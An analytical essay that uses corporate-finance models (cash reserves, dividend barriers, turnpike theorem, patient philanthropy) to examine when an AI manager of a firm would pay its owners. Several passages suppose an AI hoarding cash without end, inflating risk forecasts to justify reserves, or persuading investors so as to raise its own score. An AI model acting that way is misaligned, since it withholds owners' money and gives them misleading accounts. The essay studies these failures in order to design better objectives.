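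Magni is right about any firm that eventually pays out. The problem is a manager that earns a fair 8% but always puts off the payout for another year. Each delay costs the owners nothing if they eventually get the money. If the manager keeps delaying forever, they get nothing, and they can't identify any one decision that caused the loss.

Owners can't make up for withheld payouts by selling their shares. Suppose the firm generates $80,000 of free cash flow every year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, that is worth $1,000,000. If investors expect the firm to pay out half and keep the rest permanently, its shares are worth $500,000 in total. The owners can't raise more than that by selling the shares or borrowing against them, however much cash appears in the accounts.

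In a 2023 paper that DeAngelo and Karpoff discuss, Aivazian and Callen reply that such waste wouldn't last if people could make and enforce any bargain at no cost. Somebody would buy the firm for a little over $500,000, pay out the cash and keep the gain. DeAngelo and Karpoff agree about the takeover but say this is a different theorem, from Ronald Coase's work on bargaining. They think this kind of pressure exists in real markets too, though bargaining there is costly. The pressure would be weak in a firm whose new owner couldn't easily replace the AI running it.

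DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, estimated how much cash the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held if they had never paid dividends. The firms actually held $160 billion, or 6% of their total assets. Without the dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion, or 51%. They could have repaid all their long-term debt and still had $1.2 trillion left. It's hard to imagine them needing that much to get through a bad year.

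### How much a careful manager would keep

Bolton, Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, ask how much one more dollar inside a firm adds to the firm's value for its shareholders. For a manager whose only aim is to make shareholders richer, that amount is q, and λ is 1 because a dollar paid to shareholders is worth a dollar to them. If the firm could raise outside money at no cost, q would also be 1. When outside money is costly and the firm is short of cash, q is higher. In one of their examples, a firm with no cash invests roughly a quarter less than it ideally would, and another dollar would add about $1.10 to its value.

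In their fuller model, a firm has no outside funding and must close if its cash runs out. When cash runs low, the firm sells equipment at fire-sale prices to stay open. Holding cash also has a cost, either because shareholders have better ways to invest it or because managers might waste it. The firm therefore keeps everything it earns until its cash reaches a reserve level, and pays out anything above that. At the reserve level, a dollar is worth the same inside the firm as outside it.

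The idea goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Before his 1957 paper, actuaries mainly calculated the chance that an insurance company would be ruined. A company that wanted only to avoid ruin would let its cash grow without limit, which Albrecher, Gerber and Shiu call unrealistic in *The optimal dividend barrier in the Gamma-Omega model*. De Finetti instead looked for the policy that would give shareholders the most dividends, on average, before ruin, with later dividends counting for less.

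In the standard modern version, a firm's cash grows by μ a year on average. Profits fluctuate randomly around that average, with a yearly standard deviation of σ. If the cash hits zero, the firm closes for good. The manager discounts future dividends at a yearly rate of δ. The firm never gets bigger, so a wish to expand can't explain why it keeps money.

Let V(x) be the expected discounted value of all future dividends when the firm has x in cash. Below the reserve level b the firm pays nothing, so the owners' required return has to come entirely from expected growth in the value of the firm:

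δV = μV′ + ½σ²V″.

V′ is the value of one more dollar in the firm, which is q for a loyal manager, and V″ is the rate at which q changes as the cash builds up. A firm with no cash has closed, so V(0) = 0. At the reserve level a dollar is worth the same inside and outside, so V′(b) = 1. The best choice of b is the one at which q has just stopped falling, so V″(b) = 0. Solving the equation under these conditions gives

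b = (σ²/k) × ln[(k + μ)/(k − μ)], where k = √(μ² + 2δσ²).

A small online shop that makes $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, loses money in about three years out of ten. In thousands of dollars, μ is 10 and σ is 20. With δ at 5%, k is the square root of 140, or about 11.83. Then σ²/k is about 33.8, the logarithm is about 2.48, and b is about 84. A manager working purely for the owners would keep every dollar until the shop had $84,000 in the bank, more than eight years' average profit.

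When the shop is almost out of cash, another dollar in the business is worth about $8.10 to its owners, because it may keep the shop open. That value falls to $3.20 when the shop has $20,000 in the bank, $1.60 at $40,000, and $1.11 at $60,000. At $84,000, another dollar is worth exactly a dollar, so the manager starts paying the owners.

A more patient manager keeps a larger reserve. If δ is 1% instead of 5%, the reserve level rises to about $152,000, because distant dividends count for much more and the shop has to survive to pay them. The model also gives the average time before a shop that starts with a full reserve runs out of cash.

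| Discount rate (δ) | Reserve level | Average time until ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $57,000 | 28 years |
| 5% | $84,000 | 120 years |
| 2% | $122,000 | 890 years |
| 1% | $152,000 | 4,000 years |

So an owner who finds a large cash balance can't conclude that the manager is disloyal, because it may just be patient. In this model, though, any loyal manager that discounts the future at all will eventually start paying out. Cutting the discount rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the reserve level to about $248,000, and each further tenfold cut adds a little over $90,000.

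In this model, an AI told to keep the shop open above all else would never pay a dividend, because each extra dollar it kept would make the shop a little less likely to run out of money. With $84,000 in the bank and no dividends ever, the shop would have about a 1.5% chance of ever running out. A loyal manager with $84,000 would pay out the next dollar, even though a policy of paying out everything above a fixed level makes ruin certain in the end.

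The reserve level also depends heavily on σ. At a 5% discount rate it is $84,000, but it would be $36,000 if the shop's profits were half as volatile and $144,000 if they were twice as volatile. An AI that prepares the forecasts could therefore justify keeping another $60,000 by doubling its estimate of σ. A few ordinary years wouldn't prove it wrong, particularly if it was warning of a rare disaster.

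A careful manager needs less cash when lenders are patient. Albrecher and colleagues study a firm that can keep operating for a while after its cash runs out. Their formula would lower the shop's reserve level from $84,000 to about $70,000 if the shop could survive an average of one year in the red, and to about $58,000 if it could survive an average of four. An owner who arranged an overdraft for the shop would remove part of the AI's reason for holding cash.

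Managers also hesitate to start dividends that they may have to cut later. *Optimal ratcheting of dividends in a Brownian risk model* (Albrecher, Azcue and Muler, 2020) considers a firm that may never lower its dividend rate. If the firm can choose among a fixed set of rates, its best policy is to move up to the next one when its cash passes a threshold. The same researchers had earlier found, in a similar model, that the restriction cost shareholders little if the firm chose its increases well. A firm that fears a future cut can therefore reasonably begin with a low dividend, but that fear is a poor reason to pay none.

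Human managers have been keeping a larger share of company assets in cash for decades. Bolton and colleagues report that the median American public company outside the financial sector held 5.4% of its assets in cash and marketable securities in 1970 and 16.4% in 2022. The top quarter of companies held at least 10% in 1970 and at least 48.8% in 2022. We can't tell from these ratios whether the managers were careful or greedy, because the right reserve depends on each firm's risks and its cost of raising outside money.

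A firm's share price is a rough guide to how much the firm gains from holding more cash. *Free Cash Flow, Issuance Costs, and Stock Prices*, by Décamps, Mariotti and colleagues, presents a model in which an extra dollar of cash is worth less to a firm when its share price is high. A manager therefore has a weaker case for a bigger reserve just after a run of good years, with the shares near their peak, than when the firm is struggling.

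A firm's behavior is more revealing once the reason for its reserve has gone. Microsoft had stockpiled cash in case it lost its legal battles. In July 2004, after settling many of them, it announced a plan to pay shareholders $75 billion over four years. According to DeAngelo and colleagues, the company first estimated what it needed and then paid out the rest. That looks like prudence, because the reserve had a stated purpose and the company released the money once that purpose had gone.

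Microsoft still intended to keep some cash for acquisitions, possible investments and "any unforeseen circumstances". Every firm will always face unforeseen circumstances, so a manager that gave them as its only reason for keeping cash could use that reason forever.

### Organisations with no owners to pay

Charities and private universities show what managers do with spare money when they can't lawfully take it as profit. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, note that theories of nonprofit organisations all assume a nondistribution constraint, under which a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not hand it to the people who control it. A private university, for example, has no shareholders, and its president can't declare a dividend. The nearest thing a nonprofit has to a payout is spending on its purpose, such as scholarships, research or medical care.

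If nonprofits still accumulate money, their managers can't be doing it to collect the profits. This makes them similar to an AI manager with no use for a dividend of its own. The comparison is imperfect because university presidents and charity executives draw salaries and enjoy running large institutions, and because nonprofits have a better reason to save than most firms. They have no shares to sell, so one that runs short has to borrow, find donors or cut its work.

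The usual defence of a large endowment is fairness between generations. The economist James Tobin argued in 1974 that trustees should protect the interests of future students against the demands of present ones. Hansmann (1990) rejected this argument in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* because future students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them takes from a poorer group to give to a richer one. The same objection applies to an AI manager that withholds money from a firm's present owners to benefit wealthier future owners.

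Hansmann thought it more plausible that endowments serve as a buffer against hard times and protect a university's independence from outsiders who might threaten its funding. The reserve model gives the first reason for holding cash, and Jensen's executives had the second. Independence sounds like a nobler aim when a university is resisting a politician than when an oil company is avoiding its bankers, but in both cases the cash makes managers less dependent on outsiders for funding. An AI manager convinced of the value of its own work could sincerely give the university's reason.

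A university that holds its endowment as a buffer should spend more from it in bad years, but after the 2008 crash wealthy American universities tended to spend less. This looks more like accumulation than prudence, though rules that the universities couldn't change are partly to blame. Tait (2025) explains in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* that an endowment is a collection of funds from which the university may spend only the income, and that many of the funds carry other restrictions too.

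Legal limits on payouts can also keep money inside an institution. *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky? (2015)* presents a model in which universities choose the size of their endowments according to how productive their own projects are. Once the model includes a 7% legal limit on yearly payouts, it matches the size and investments of real endowments. The limit harms universities that value what their own projects produce, because they can't draw freely on the endowment when they need it, but it has little effect on the others. If this is right, a large endowment is weaker evidence of a president's motives than it seems.

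A university president may have little reason to spend the endowment even where the rules allow it. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011) suggests that a large fund brings a university prestige and a good ranking, and lets it make believable long-term promises to the staff it wants to hire. Donors also like to support something permanent, and would be hard to persuade to fund a plan to spend everything, climb the rankings for twenty years and then fade into obscurity. An AI manager could find a large balance useful for similar reasons, since suppliers and customers prefer to deal with a firm that will clearly still exist next year.

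The strongest evidence of self-interest comes from *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006), which studied nonprofits with larger endowments than they seemed to need. Most of the excess endowments persisted, and the organisations that held them did not increase their programme spending or investment any faster than others, which suggests they were not saving up to expand. These organisations also spent less on charitable work and paid their chief executives, officers and directors more.

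The higher pay could be innocent, because a rich organisation can afford to compete for better managers. Saving year after year while spending less on the charity's purpose is harder to explain innocently. But salaried people ran all these organisations, so the study can't show whether they wanted higher pay or a bigger institution, and an AI could share only the second motive.

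## How time horizon decides when a manager pays

The online shop in the reserve model never grew, so a more patient manager could only justify keeping a larger reserve. But most firms can invest the money they keep and have more later. A manager that won't need the money for many years may then keep all of it, even if it cares a great deal about the owners.

### A project with a known date

Suppose the printing firm's AI wants to print as many copies as possible of a history of its town, to give away on the town's bicentenary in τ years. It also cares how wealthy the owners will be on that day, and it values each dollar they have then as much as λ dollars of printing.

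The firm has some free cash flow every year. The AI puts whatever it keeps into equipment that is useful only for this book, so it can't pay that money to the owners later. The investment grows at g a year because its earnings buy more of the same equipment. Each year the firm has a chance h of losing all of the equipment, perhaps in a fire. Owners who receive a payout invest it at r.

With continuous compounding, a dollar kept today will on average provide exp((g − h)τ) dollars for printing on the day, where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A dollar paid today will have become exp(rτ) dollars in the owners' hands, which the AI counts as λ exp(rτ). It therefore keeps the dollar as long as exp((g − h)τ) is greater than λ exp(rτ). Dividing both sides by exp(rτ) gives the rule for keeping:

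exp((g − h − r)τ) > λ.

Suppose g is 15%, h is 3% and r is 5%, so that after allowing for losses, money grows 7 percentage points a year faster inside the firm than outside it. Suppose also that λ is 2, so the AI values a dollar paid to the owners twice as much as a dollar on its own book. Twenty years before the bicentenary, a dollar kept in the firm will grow to $11.02 on average by that date. A dollar paid out will grow to $2.72, which the AI counts as $5.44, so it keeps the money. Five years before, a dollar kept will grow to $1.82 on average, and the AI counts a dollar paid out as $2.57, so it pays.

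The AI starts paying when the two sides are equal, at τ = ln λ / (g − h − r). Here that is 0.693 / 0.07, or 9.9 years. It pays nothing until 9.9 years before the bicentenary, then pays out all the firm's new free cash flow. If the bicentenary were 40 years away, the owners would wait about 30 years for their first payout, even though the AI puts their wealth ahead of its own project.

| Payout weight (λ) | Payouts begin, if g is 15% | Payouts begin, if g is 10% |
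|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never |
| 1.5 | 5.8 years before the date | 20.3 years before |
| 2 | 9.9 years before | 34.7 years before |
| 5 | 23.0 years before | 80.5 years before |
| 10 | 32.9 years before | 115.1 years before |

Making the AI care more about its owners brings payouts forward surprisingly little, because the money it retains compounds. At a return of 15%, raising λ from 2 to 10 makes the AI care five times as much but brings the first payout forward by only 23 years.

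The AI's estimate of h matters as much as its estimate of g. If it thought the firm had a 10% chance each year of losing the investment, it would expect money to grow no faster inside the firm than outside, and with λ at 2 it would pay at once, however distant the date. h should also include the chance that the owners will remove the AI and scrap its project.

The order reverses if the owners can earn more than the firm. With g at 7%, money kept in the firm grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the owners' investments. An AI with λ at 0.8 would then pay out everything until about 22 years before the bicentenary and keep everything after that, because the owners' higher return takes that long to make up for the lower weight.

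### When the manager can pay later instead

The 9.9-year figure depends on the equipment being useless for anything but the book. If the AI could sell the equipment at full value on the day of the bicentenary and give the money to the owners, it would have no reason to pay them any earlier. With 20 years to go, a dollar paid today would bring them $2.72 by then, while a dollar kept until then would bring them $11.02 on average.

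An AI with λ at 2 and an AI with λ at 0.5 would both keep everything until the last day. The first would then pay it all to the owners, while the second would spend it all on printing the book. Until that day, the owners couldn't tell from the firm's payouts which AI they had.

The owners need money to live on during the 20 years before the bicentenary, and some of them may die before then. Having the firm keep the money would suit them very well if they cared only about their wealth on that date, as the AI assumes.

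### When good investments run out

All these figures assume constant returns: the firm earns 15% on its millionth dollar, just as it did on its first. The AI therefore keeps either everything or nothing. A real printing firm would run out of good investments, and as its returns fell, the AI would start paying the owners earlier than these figures show.

Suppose the project equipment is again useful only for the book, and λ is 2. The firm has $80,000 of free cash flow a year, of which it can invest $50,000 at 15% and the rest only at 10%. Twenty years before the bicentenary, a dollar invested at 10% will grow to $4.06 on average, but the AI values a dollar paid out at $5.44. It therefore keeps $50,000 and pays the owners $30,000. It would have begun these payouts 34.7 years before the bicentenary.

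The less the AI values the owners, the further returns in the firm must fall before it pays them. With 20 years to go and λ at 0.5, the AI would pay out only money that would earn less than about 4.5% in the firm. With λ at zero, it would keep any money that had even a small chance of helping the book.

Economists find a similar pattern in firms whose managers work purely for the shareholders. In *Numerical approximation of a cash-constrained firm value with investment opportunities* (2016), the gain from extra equipment levels off as a firm grows, and the firm does best to pay dividends only once it reaches a certain size, which depends on its industry. Until then, even a loyal manager would pay the owners nothing.

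A loyal manager may also delay dividends to save for one large purchase. *A mixed singular/switching control problem for a dividend policy* (2008) considers a firm that can pay to adopt a better technology. If the technology is valuable enough, the manager postpones dividends to afford it. But if the firm's cash falls too low, the manager abandons the plan for good and pays out any surplus, because the shareholders would rather have dividends now than wait for larger ones that are too far off. An AI that always has another reason to save differs from this manager, who can decide that waiting is no longer worthwhile.

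### The turnpike theorem

The AI that ends by printing books and the AI that ends by paying the owners behave alike for so long because having as much money as possible on the last day serves both goals. The turnpike theorem in economics is a more general result of this kind. Over a long enough period, the best plan stays close to one steady course for most of that time, almost regardless of where it starts and has to end.

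The name "turnpike" comes from the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, who studied how a planner should build up an economy's capital. They compared the problem to a drive through country with one fast road and many minor ones. On a short trip the driver may do best on the minor roads, but on a long one it will "always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if that adds distance at each end. In their model the turnpike is the mix of capital that grows fastest. The planner holds that mix through the middle years even when the goal is to finish with a quite different one.

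Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a version for problems in which the cost of straying from a target rises with the square of the distance. If the whole period lasts T years, then after t years the gap between the best plan and the steady course is at most a constant times

exp(−νt) + exp(−ν(T − t)).

The number ν measures how quickly the plan settles and does not depend on T. The first term shrinks as time passes, and the second grows as the end approaches. If ν were 0.5 and the period lasted 40 years, the sum would be about 1 at either end and less than 0.0001 halfway through. A nearly optimal plan is therefore to move quickly to the steady course, stay there, and leave it shortly before the end.

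An AI's conduct in the middle of a long plan gives a firm's owners little evidence of its final goal. It could spend decades buying the same fast-growing assets whether it ultimately aimed to fund a charity, build a monument or enrich the shareholders. If an owner asked for a dividend in year 15, it could refuse and cite the same figures in each case.

Under the theorem, managers with different goals can still behave differently. The starting point and the destination have little influence, but what a manager values along the way shapes the steady course. A manager that cared whether the owners had an income each year would follow a course that included payouts. Owners can therefore learn more about a manager's goals from regular payouts than from a promise about the final year, though a manager may also make regular payouts just to keep its job.

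### Why a short horizon isn't enough

Giving an AI a near date instead of a distant one, with no other change, makes it spend money on its own goal rather than hoard it, so the owners still don't get paid.

If the AI cares only about how many books it prints by the end of December, it won't buy a press that takes seven years to pay for itself. It will spend the firm's spare $80,000 on paper and overtime, enough for 16,000 more books at $5 each. The owners get neither a payout nor a press. The AI would also have good reason to spend the winter cushion and skip maintenance, since any trouble wouldn't come until January.

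The switching formula gives the same answer. On the last day, τ is zero and the left side of the rule for keeping equals 1, so the AI pays only if λ is at least 1. Shortening the horizon removes the extra value that money gains by growing in the firm, but it does not raise λ.

A shorter time horizon does help if the AI already cares enough about the owners. With λ at 1.25 and the earlier returns, payouts begin 3.2 years before the date the AI plans toward. An AI planning one year ahead would therefore pay out everything it could, while an otherwise identical AI planning 20 years ahead would pay nothing. So a developer who has made an AI value its owners' income could still undo that work by giving it a very long-term target.

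### A manager that wants only to pay

Suppose an AI manager's only goal is to make payouts to the firm's owners. It adds up every dollar they will ever receive, discounting later dollars at a yearly rate of δ, which may be lower than the owners' own rate.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, a dollar that the AI keeps for t years and then pays counts as exp(0.09t) dollars paid today. That comes to $1.09 after one year, $2.46 after ten and $90 after fifty. If the firm must close on a fixed date, the AI pays everything on the last day.

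If the firm has no closing date, there is no best plan, because whatever day the AI chooses for the payout, a later day would be better. But never paying scores zero, the worst possible result. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983 about a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Waiting another day would always make the wine better, but someone who waits forever never tastes it.

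The same problem can arise in planning a whole economy. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans examined a model in which society divides its output between consumption and investment. A best plan existed at a discount rate of zero, but not at any negative rate, which counts later consumption for more than earlier consumption.

We can't predict what an AI with such a goal would do, because the usual prediction is that an agent follows its best plan, and here there is no best plan. An AI that picked a date and stuck to it would eventually pay, but one that reconsidered every January would always decide to wait another year and so never pay. Its outward behavior would be the same as that of an AI that cared nothing for its owners.

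No firm can grow at 10% forever. A firm that started with $1,000,000 would have $100 trillion after 184 years, which is roughly the world's yearly output. Its returns would have to fall before then, and the AI would start paying once the return on another dollar, less the yearly chance of losing it, was no higher than δ, but the present owners would be long dead by that point.

### Paying a steady share

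The AI defers payouts because it treats an owner's millionth dollar as just as valuable as the first. If each additional dollar is worth less to the owner than the one before, a very large payment in the distant future can't make up for decades without payouts, so the AI has a reason to spread its payments out.

Economists usually use a number, γ, to measure how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the yearly payout grows. Doubling the payout divides that value by 2 to the power γ. When γ is 0, the value stays the same, which is the linear case. When γ is 1 it halves, and when γ is 2 it falls to a quarter.

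The best plan follows in a few steps. Money kept in the firm gains g a year, less the discount δ. The AI will want to move payouts from now to later until the value of an extra dollar of payout falls at exactly g − δ a year, at which point it gains nothing by moving any more. For that to happen, payouts must grow at (g − δ)/γ a year. If the AI pays out a constant share s of the firm's capital each year, capital grows at g − s, and so do payouts. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

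s = g − (g − δ)/γ = (δ − (1 − γ)g)/γ.

With δ at 1% and g at 10%, the share is 1% a year if γ is 1 and 5.5% if γ is 2. A firm with $1,000,000 in capital would start by paying its owners $10,000 a year in the first case and $55,000 in the second. Payouts would grow at 9% a year in the first case and 4.5% in the second, so the first firm's payouts would overtake the second's after about 38 years. Owners aged 30 and owners aged 70 might reasonably prefer different AIs.

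Payouts don't start if the value of each extra dollar falls only slightly. At these rates, the formula gives a positive share only if γ is above 0.9. At or below that level, the AI again has no best plan, because the gain from waiting outweighs the falling value of each extra dollar.

Higher returns can raise or lower payouts. If g doubled to 20%, the AI with γ at 2 would raise its share from 5.5% to 10.5%, because the firm would be much richer in future and could afford to pay more now. The AI with γ at 1 would still pay 1%. With γ at 0.95, the share would fall from about 0.5% to nothing. Owners can't assume that a more productive AI will pay them more, even if payouts are its only goal.

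### Patient philanthropy

Donors have debated the same choice for years: whether a foundation should make grants now or invest the money and make larger ones later. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*, the economist Philip Trammell argued for waiting. At a return of 5%, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years. Later donors should also know more about what works, and Trammell thinks the best time to spend is probably in the future.

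Trammell uses land to show how cheaply a patient buyer can acquire claims on the distant future. A 100-year lease costs around 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone who buys land and sells such a lease gets the use of it after the first century for about a tenth of the full price. Most people care little about what happens that far ahead, so they sell these claims cheaply to anyone who does. An AI manager with a very low δ would find many such bargains, and each would be a reason to keep money in the firm.

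Even Trammell doesn't recommend saving everything. If the good that money does is logarithmic in the rate of spending (γ = 1) and the present is an ordinary time, patient donors as a group should spend a yearly share of their assets equal to their discount rate, as the formula for the steady share also implies. Trammell builds that rate from the yearly chances that humanity goes extinct, that somebody seizes the fund and that its trustees drift away from its purpose. If these add up to 1%, donors should spend 1% a year. Trammell roughly estimated that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, was spending about 5% of its assets a year, which seemed a little high to Trammell.

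Donors who share a cause also affect one another. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, notes that a patient donor must consider how spending now would change what less patient donors do. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that when donors fund the same public good, in the simplest cases the patient ones spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

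The same split could arise between a firm and a government. Suppose a household lives partly on state benefits and partly on payouts from a firm run by a very patient AI that cares about the household's welfare. The AI might invest everything and leave the state to support the household for 50 years, planning to take over that support afterward. Although the AI would be acting out of concern for the household, the household would be no better off during that time than if the AI were hoarding the money.

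*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that the strategy needs investments to grow faster than the economy. If the people who will eventually receive the money get richer as fast as the fund does, waiting achieves much less. Suppose the firm's payouts are small compared with the owners' other income, which grows at 3% a year, and γ is 2. An extra dollar is then worth about 6% less to the owners each year because they are richer. With a discount rate of 1% as well, the firm must earn more than 7% a year to justify the delay, before any allowance for losses. Trammell replies that returns have been high enough, because market interest rates also reflect most people's impatience.

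That reply may be right about foundations, but a firm's money belongs to its owners. A patient donor gives up their own chance to spend, but an AI manager with a δ of 1%, working for owners who would choose 5%, makes those owners wait for benefits they value less than an earlier payment.

### The corporate life cycle

Human-run companies have no set end date either, so in principle their managers could always defer payouts for another year. Many companies pay anyway, and they tend to start at a particular stage in their development.

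A young company with more good projects than cash keeps all its earnings and asks investors for more money. Sethi and Taksar (2002), in *Optimal Financing of a Corporation Subject To Random Returns*, found that this is the best policy for a firm whose assets are below a certain threshold. Later, good projects become scarcer while the old ones keep bringing in money, and the company enters what economists call the distribution phase. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, such mature firms dominate the stock market.

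Falling returns explain much of this pattern. As g on the next project falls towards what the owners could earn elsewhere, the case for paying the money out gets stronger. But falling returns can't be the whole explanation, because the oil companies Jensen described kept drilling after their returns had fallen. The short careers of human executives don't explain the pattern either. An executive who will retire in five years has less use for a project that pays off in the distant future, but could still spend the money on one that pays off sooner, so other pressures must make firms pay some of it to shareholders.

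An AI-run firm might keep growing for longer than a human-run one. A human-run printing firm that has bought all the presses it can use would need new managers and new expertise to enter another industry. An AI that already had the expertise, and could run more copies of itself cheaply, might continue to find projects that earned 15%. Even a loyal AI would then have a good reason to delay payouts longer than a human manager would.

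### Payouts at the largest AI spenders

A mature company can also go back to investing its cash rather than paying it out, as young companies do. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have been spending heavily on data centres for AI. They paid out 27.4% of the cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2025 and 9.3% in the same months of 2026, the lowest share in at least 15 years, according to 李 (2026), in *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*.

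| First nine months, five companies together | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share repurchases | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37.0 billion |
| Operating cash flow minus capital spending | $143.5 billion | −$14.0 billion |

The companies' operating cash flow rose 29% to a record $542.9 billion, but their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. Alphabet and Meta, which together bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025, bought back none in the same period of 2026. Amazon pays no dividend and hasn't repurchased shares since 2022. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, doesn't expect this to change soon, as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026.

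Humans run all five companies, so these figures aren't direct evidence about AI managers, but they show how quickly payouts can shrink when managers see a much better use for the money. In terms of the switching formula, the managers' estimate of g rose, and they moved money that had been going to shareholders into buildings and chips. Whether the shareholders will gain depends on what the data centres eventually earn.

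The last line of the table is free cash flow as financial analysts often use the term, which differs from Jensen's measure. If some of the data centres turn out to earn less than their cost of capital, the five companies had free cash flow in Jensen's sense and spent it on those data centres.

Unlike Jensen's oil companies, the five companies spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. They had to fund their remaining $50.6 billion of payouts from savings, borrowing or new shares, so they can't ignore investors' doubts for as long as the oil companies did.

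## Objectives that would make a manager pay

Owners can't learn much about an AI manager's goal by watching it partway through a long plan, but the people who build the AI or write its instructions can try to choose that goal beforehand. The choice is easy to get wrong, because several objectives that sound good for owners would lead the AI to pay them nothing.

A few years on, the printing firm has 100 units of surplus cash, at $1,000 a unit, and the rest of the business is worth 700 units. The AI manager has already filled the winter reserve and funded every project that should earn at least 8%. It can pay the 100 units to the owners, leave them on deposit, or buy more presses that would earn 3%. If π is zero, the AI gains nothing indirectly by paying, so it pays a unit only if λ is at least q.

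| Objective | λ | q | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the bank balance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximise the firm's value | 0 | 1, or less if investors distrust the AI | 0 |
| Maximise the owners' total return | 1 | 1, or less if investors distrust the AI | 100 |
| Act as the owners' fiduciary | 1 | slightly below 1 | 100 |
| Print one book | 0 | tiny, but above 0 | 0 |
| Print one book, with a slight concern for the owners | 0.001 | 0.001 once 61 units are left | 39 |
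| Follow the owners' instructions | irrelevant | irrelevant | whatever they say |

Each row uses the units of its own goal, so λ and q are comparable only within a row.

### Goals about the firm

An AI that wants the largest bank balance places no value on money paid out to the owners. Vending-Bench, a test in which AI agents run a simulated vending machine business, sets them roughly this goal. The goal is also bad for the firm, because an AI with a near deadline would turn down excellent presses that couldn't earn back their price in time.

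Telling the AI to maximise the firm's value fixes that problem, because a good press is worth more than it costs. But a dividend lowers the firm's value by taking cash out of it. Even if investors expected the AI to waste some of the surplus and valued each retained unit at only 0.6, keeping a unit would still add 0.6 to the AI's score, while paying it out would add nothing. The AI could also raise its score by selling new shares, which would make the firm bigger without making the existing owners richer.

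If the AI's target is the price of one share, it has a reason to pay its owners only when investors distrust it, and then only by buying back shares. Suppose the firm has 100 shares, a business worth 700, and 100 units of surplus cash that investors value at 0.6 a unit. The firm is then worth 760, or 7.6 a share. If the AI spends the cash buying back shares at 8 each, it retires 12.5 of them, and the remaining 87.5 shares divide a business worth 700, which is 8 each. A dividend would instead cut the price to 7. If investors trusted the AI and valued the cash in full, the shares would already be worth 8, and a buyback at that price would not raise it.

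### Goals about the owners

The owners' total return is what they receive in payouts plus what their shares are worth. An AI that maximises this total has λ = 1. When investors value retained cash at 0.6 of its face value, the owners have 800 if the AI pays out the surplus and 760 if it keeps it, so the AI pays. If investors value the cash in full, the AI is indifferent between the two, as Miller and Modigliani would predict.

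This is a much better objective, but how well it works depends heavily on who estimates q. An AI that wrongly believes another press will earn 10% forever, when the owners could earn 8% elsewhere, estimates q at 1.25 and buys the press. An AI that scores itself by the share price can raise q by persuading investors to share its optimism. And if it adds up payouts over an unlimited future, it can keep deferring them forever, like a manager whose only goal is to pay.

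A fiduciary is someone who manages money for other people and must put their interests first, as a trustee does. A fiduciary AI also has λ at 1. It treats the money as already the owners', so it needs a reason to keep it, and it values a retained unit only by what that unit will do for them. If the firm's deposit account pays a little less than the owners could get on an equally safe deposit, q is slightly below 1 and the AI pays out all 100 units.

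A fiduciary also has to use the owners' discount rate instead of its own. In the reserve model, an AI that discounted the future at 1% a year would hold almost twice as much cash as owners with a 5% rate would want, and it could sincerely believe it was being loyal.

Attitudes to risk raise the same difficulty. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, a series of reports on what attitude to risk an AI should have when acting for someone, notes that most people are at least moderately averse to risk but differ considerably. A firm with thousands of owners therefore has no single attitude for the AI to copy. This is an argument for paying out a surplus, because each owner can then put the money somewhere as safe or risky as they like.

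### Goals that need only so much money

Suppose the AI cares about nothing except printing one edition of the town history. Twenty units will probably be enough, but paper could become more expensive or a press could break. Say that every extra 10 units of cash halves the chance of failure. With K units, the chance that the book gets printed is then

1 − 2^(−K/10).

That is 50% with 10 units, 75% with 20, about 97% with 50 and about 99.9% with 100. The value of one more unit is the rate at which this chance rises, so

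q = 0.069 × 2^(−K/10).

The first unit raises the chance of success by nearly 7 percentage points, and the hundredth raises it by less than 0.01 of a point. By then q has fallen about a thousandfold but is still above zero, so if λ is zero, the AI keeps all 100 units as insurance, even though the book would almost certainly have been fine with half as many.

Now suppose the AI cares very slightly about the owners, and values a unit in their hands as much as a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of printing the book. Then λ is 0.001, and q falls to that level when 61 units are left, so the AI pays out the other 39.

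| λ | Units kept | Units paid | Chance the book fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 94 | 6 | 0.14% |
| 0.001 | 61 | 39 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 28 | 72 | 14% |

If the firm had 1,000 units of surplus instead of 100, the AI with λ at 0.001 would still keep only 61 and pay out 939, while the AI with λ at zero would keep all 1,000. Each tenfold cut in λ makes the AI keep about 33 more units, however large the surplus.

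An AI with an unlimited goal is much harder to satisfy. If it wants to print as many books as it can, and the cost of a book doesn't change, q is the same for the thousandth unit as for the first, and a λ below q has no effect. Developers who can give an AI a limited goal therefore only need to make it care a little about the owners, even if it cares more about its other aims.

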